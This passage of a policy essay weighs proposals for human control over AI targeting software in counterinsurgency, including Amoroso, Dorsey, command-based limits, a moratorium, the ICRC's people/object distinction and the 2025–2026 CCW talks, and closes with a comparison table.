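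The problem is that the human reviewer becomes involved only after the man has already become a target. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes a common assumption that errors in decision-support systems are not critical because human oversight can correct them later. She thinks this assumption has led people to underestimate how the software affects decisions. If an officer's file on the man at the culvert contained only a location, a score and a count of nearby civilians, he could use it to protect the bystanders but not to determine whether the man was a farmer or a bomber.

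Supporters can reply that the officer should get the recordings, the possible innocent explanations and the authority to send a patrol. That would help a great deal, but he would then be deciding whether the man is an insurgent, which is control over identification at a late stage. No person would have examined the other suspects on the list, and soldiers might arrest some of them because they were listed.

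### Control over identification

Amoroso and colleagues want to extend meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. They model their proposal on the ICRC's 2021 recommendations on autonomous weapons. It would require that people be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad recommendations.

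In the case of the man at the culvert, an officer would have to know that the program rated him as suspicious because of the place, the hour and the spade, and would need some way to find out about the irrigation. Under URSA's rule, the machine alerted a person only after its own rating of suspicion had risen. That would not be enough, because the person must be able to question how the machine arrived at the rating.

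A good accuracy record does not remove this need because, as the paper points out, statistics about a system do not predict what it will do in a single case. A program could be right about 95 per cent of the people it flags across a province and still be wrong about almost every farmer who irrigates at night.

The authors also distinguish two kinds of time pressure. In a nuclear attack, the time is short because a missile usually arrives in under 30 minutes. In Gaza, on the account of Israeli intelligence officers, superiors created the pressure by demanding that people keep pace with the software. Most of the pressure in counterinsurgency is probably of the second kind. The man has already visited the culvert three times, so soldiers could inspect it in the morning. (They would be taking a risk, since it may contain a bomb.)

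Even with enough time, an officer may have a personal reason to agree with the machine. His superiors will blame him if he wrongly overrides it, but he can blame the software if he accepts a bad recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow down the most serious decisions, a clear allocation of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches officers to question the system as well as operate it. They would prefer to put these measures in a treaty, but would settle for military manuals.

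In counterinsurgency, the army could investigate everyone the software flags and still keep nearly all the time it saved, although a commander will object that the checking wastes that time. In nuclear early warning, by contrast, the authors argue that verification could use up everything that AI gains. In an invented counterinsurgency example, a team of ten analysts working eight-hour days would need 125 days to watch 10,000 hours of video. If software reduced the video to 30 suspicious men and each took one person a full day to investigate, the same team would finish in three days.

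One of their legal arguments is less convincing. They say that because Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack people it may not lawfully attack, and therefore broke the law. But a force that made 500 strikes with a 1 per cent error rate would have a more than 99 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. On that reasoning almost any long air campaign would be unlawful, even one that used no software. Their other argument, that Israel failed to take precautions, is much stronger because it concerns what officers could have checked in each case.

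Dorsey focuses on the rule of proportionality. Armies already use casualty models, blast-radius calculations and a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths. She worries that software will speed up this shift from judgement to calculation, until the numbers determine a commander's decision.

Her worry makes sense because the right decision can differ even when the number is the same. Four expected civilian deaths might be tragic but lawful if the target is about to send out a truck bomb, and plainly excessive if he is a lookout. The number may also leave out the chance that the target is a civilian. Suppose the army waits until the man from the culvert is at home with four relatives, and a strike would kill everyone. If he is 40 per cent likely to be an insurgent, and so 60 per cent likely to be a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths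 is 4.6. A model that counts only bystanders would give 4.

Numerical limits can also protect people. The American limit of zero for low-level commanders fighting Islamic State may have saved more lives than an angry commander's judgement would have. Dorsey accepts that such tools sometimes help to protect civilians, and her argument leaves room for them. A commander could treat a limit as a reason to refuse a strike, but never as sufficient reason to approve one.

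### Control through command

A third group would move human control earlier. A commander would set the mission, area, duration, kinds of target and level of error she will tolerate, and the machine would then act within those limits. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt compares such orders to advance care directives, in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide.

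Commanders already work this way with people. A general does not approve each shot, but we still hold him responsible for his orders. He can also think more carefully the week before an operation than an officer can while a drone is running out of fuel. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups the available controls into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and human supervision. Limits on the environment might include keeping civilians out of an area, which would make anyone found digging there much more suspicious.

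Counterinsurgents can rarely clear civilians from a farming district, so an order to attack anyone who digs at a culvert on a particular road after dark would cover farmers as well as bombers. A commander could have full control over that order and still authorise a farmer's death.

The tolerance for error is also hard to enforce. If a commander permits one wrong strike in 20, testers would need 59 correct results in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the weapon meets the limit, or 93 results if one was wrong. For each result, somebody would have to establish who the target actually was. Tests with role players cannot supply these results, because the testers themselves decide whether an actor digging at a culvert is an insurgent or a farmer.

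A supporter of command might answer that a commander who doesn't know the error rate should give a narrower order, such as telling the drone to watch the man and warn the patrol but not to attack him. This makes the proposal fairly safe with a careful commander, but it offers little protection against one who wants more strikes.

### Is control the right requirement?

The philosopher Nathan Wood and others question whether meaningful human control is the right thing to demand. Wood has argued that autonomous weapons vary too much for the objection about responsibility gaps to count against all of them.

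A sceptic can argue that the law exists to protect people, and that human control is only one way of doing so. The teams in Uruzgan and Kabul had plenty of human control and still killed civilians. If a machine made half as many mistakes, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths. The phrase "human control" is also so vague that governments with opposite policies can endorse it. On this view, armies should instead be required to obey existing law and show that their methods work, whether they use people or machines.

 

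This argument is persuasive for tasks whose results anyone can check, but much weaker for the man at the culvert, because nobody has a record of which men at culverts were bombers. Without that record, an army cannot show that its software is better than its analysts, so requiring someone to investigate him is a reasonable substitute for an unmeasurable error rate. The sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has measured the analysts' error rate either, so armies should investigate the results of strikes whether analysts or software chose the targets.

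Russia's government takes a position that sounds similar. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies, that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. This position should not satisfy a philosopher who wants proof of good results, because it gives outsiders no way to check the results.

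### A moratorium

Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium. The argument for stopping first is that an army that wants to use the software should bear the burden of proof. People the software wrongly identifies as threats may be killed, and those who survive usually can't complain. A headquarters that has cut its analysts and reorganised around the software will also find it hard to go back.

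The effects of a moratorium would depend on which systems it covered. If it stopped only autonomous weapons, programs such as Lavender could continue to produce names for officers to approve. A moratorium on all AI in targeting would also remove alerts that a civilian has entered the target area. For counterinsurgency, the most defensible version would stop software from proposing people as targets but allow it to detect civilians and protected buildings.

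Opponents will say that a pause would make armies rely on human judgement again, which has also led them to kill the wrong people, and that insurgents will not pause. The first point is true, but the man at the culvert would probably be safer, because without the program perhaps nobody would have noticed him. If he is a bomber, the patrol would be in more danger, and supporters of a moratorium should admit that risk. An army could reduce it by searching culverts before patrols cross them, which does not require identifying anyone.

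### The ICRC's line between people and objects

In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its main distinction is between people and objects.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ban would cover a drone that attacked anyone digging at a culvert, however accurate it was. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because it might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that these weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups.

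The ICRC paper would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. Insurgents depend heavily on objects that also have civilian uses, such as pickup trucks, houses and mobile phones. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon might be allowed to destroy their rocket launcher but not the truck that brought it.

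One objection to a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that it would forbid even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ICRC supports the ban partly because of concerns about ethics and proliferation, so better accuracy alone would not change its position.

A more serious gap for counterinsurgency is that the ban applies only to weapons. If software lists the man at the culvert and an officer approves the strike after a glance, no autonomous weapon has selected him, so the ban does not cover the strike. In a separate legal paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that using AI in targeting risks eroding existing legal limits. But it proposes no specific prohibition for decision support like the one it proposes for weapons, and relies instead on the principle that people must make the legal determinations themselves.

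### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Dorsey notes that since 2013 the talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator's intervention. A program that only lists suspects does not meet this definition. If the program passed the man's location straight to a drone that attacked him, the program and drone together might count as one autonomous weapon. If an officer approved the name first, even in 20 seconds, the combination probably would not count.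 The draft therefore does not cover the kind of cursory approval that most worries Amoroso and colleagues.

An earlier version, from November 2024, covered weapons that "identify and/or select" a target and attack it. The December wording covers only weapons that do all three. A government could now argue that a drone sent to find a particular man is outside the definition because an analyst had already identified him. Under the draft, a weapon can still be autonomous when a person sets the parameters of its targets, which partly blocks this argument.

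For weapons that do fit, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and take measures against automation bias. Most of this is control through command, since the draft does not require a person to approve each attack.

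The December draft also said that states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft no longer included that restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored in a stricter form. The July draft also contained no ban on targeting people.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements define lethal autonomous weapons and cover the applicable law, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. He did not mention decision-support systems, so the final text probably leaves them out. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

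The review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with this text. At least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, according to WGCU, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

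The governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

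Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

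Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what a future instrument would mean for the challenges of algorithmic warfare. So far, it would probably mean very little for software that lists suspected insurgents. Amoroso and colleagues suggest a separate treaty on military AI that would go beyond autonomous weapons, though they admit the politics are unfavourable. Supporters of binding rules could also leave the consensus process, as the states that banned landmines did. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join the resulting treaty, so it would not bind them.

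### What each proposal lets the machine do alone

Few of these proposals mention detention, and several leave out other steps too, so some entries in the table are inferences from the proposal's reasoning. "Advise" means the software may make a suggestion, but a person must be able to check it before anyone acts on it. The argument that armies can reverse a mistaken detention might justify a looser rule in the detention column, but only for brief stops.

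| Proposal | Detecting | Identifying | Nominating | Detaining | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | No |
| Control over identification (Amoroso and colleagues, Dorsey) | Yes | Advise | Advise | Advise | No |
| Control through command | Yes | Yes, within the commander's limits | Yes, within the commander's limits | Possibly, within the commander's limits | Yes, within the commander's limits |
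| Sceptics | Yes, if lawful and shown to work | Yes, if lawful and shown to work | Yes, if lawful and shown to work | Yes, if lawful and shown to work | Yes, if lawful and shown to work |
| Moratorium on software that proposes people as targets | Yes, to protect civilians | No | No | No | No |
| ICRC | Yes | Advise | Advise | Advise | Never people; only objects that are military by nature |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Covered only as part of an autonomous weapon | Covered only as part of an autonomous weapon | Covered only as part of an autonomous weapon | Not addressed | Yes, with limits and "context-appropriate" human control |
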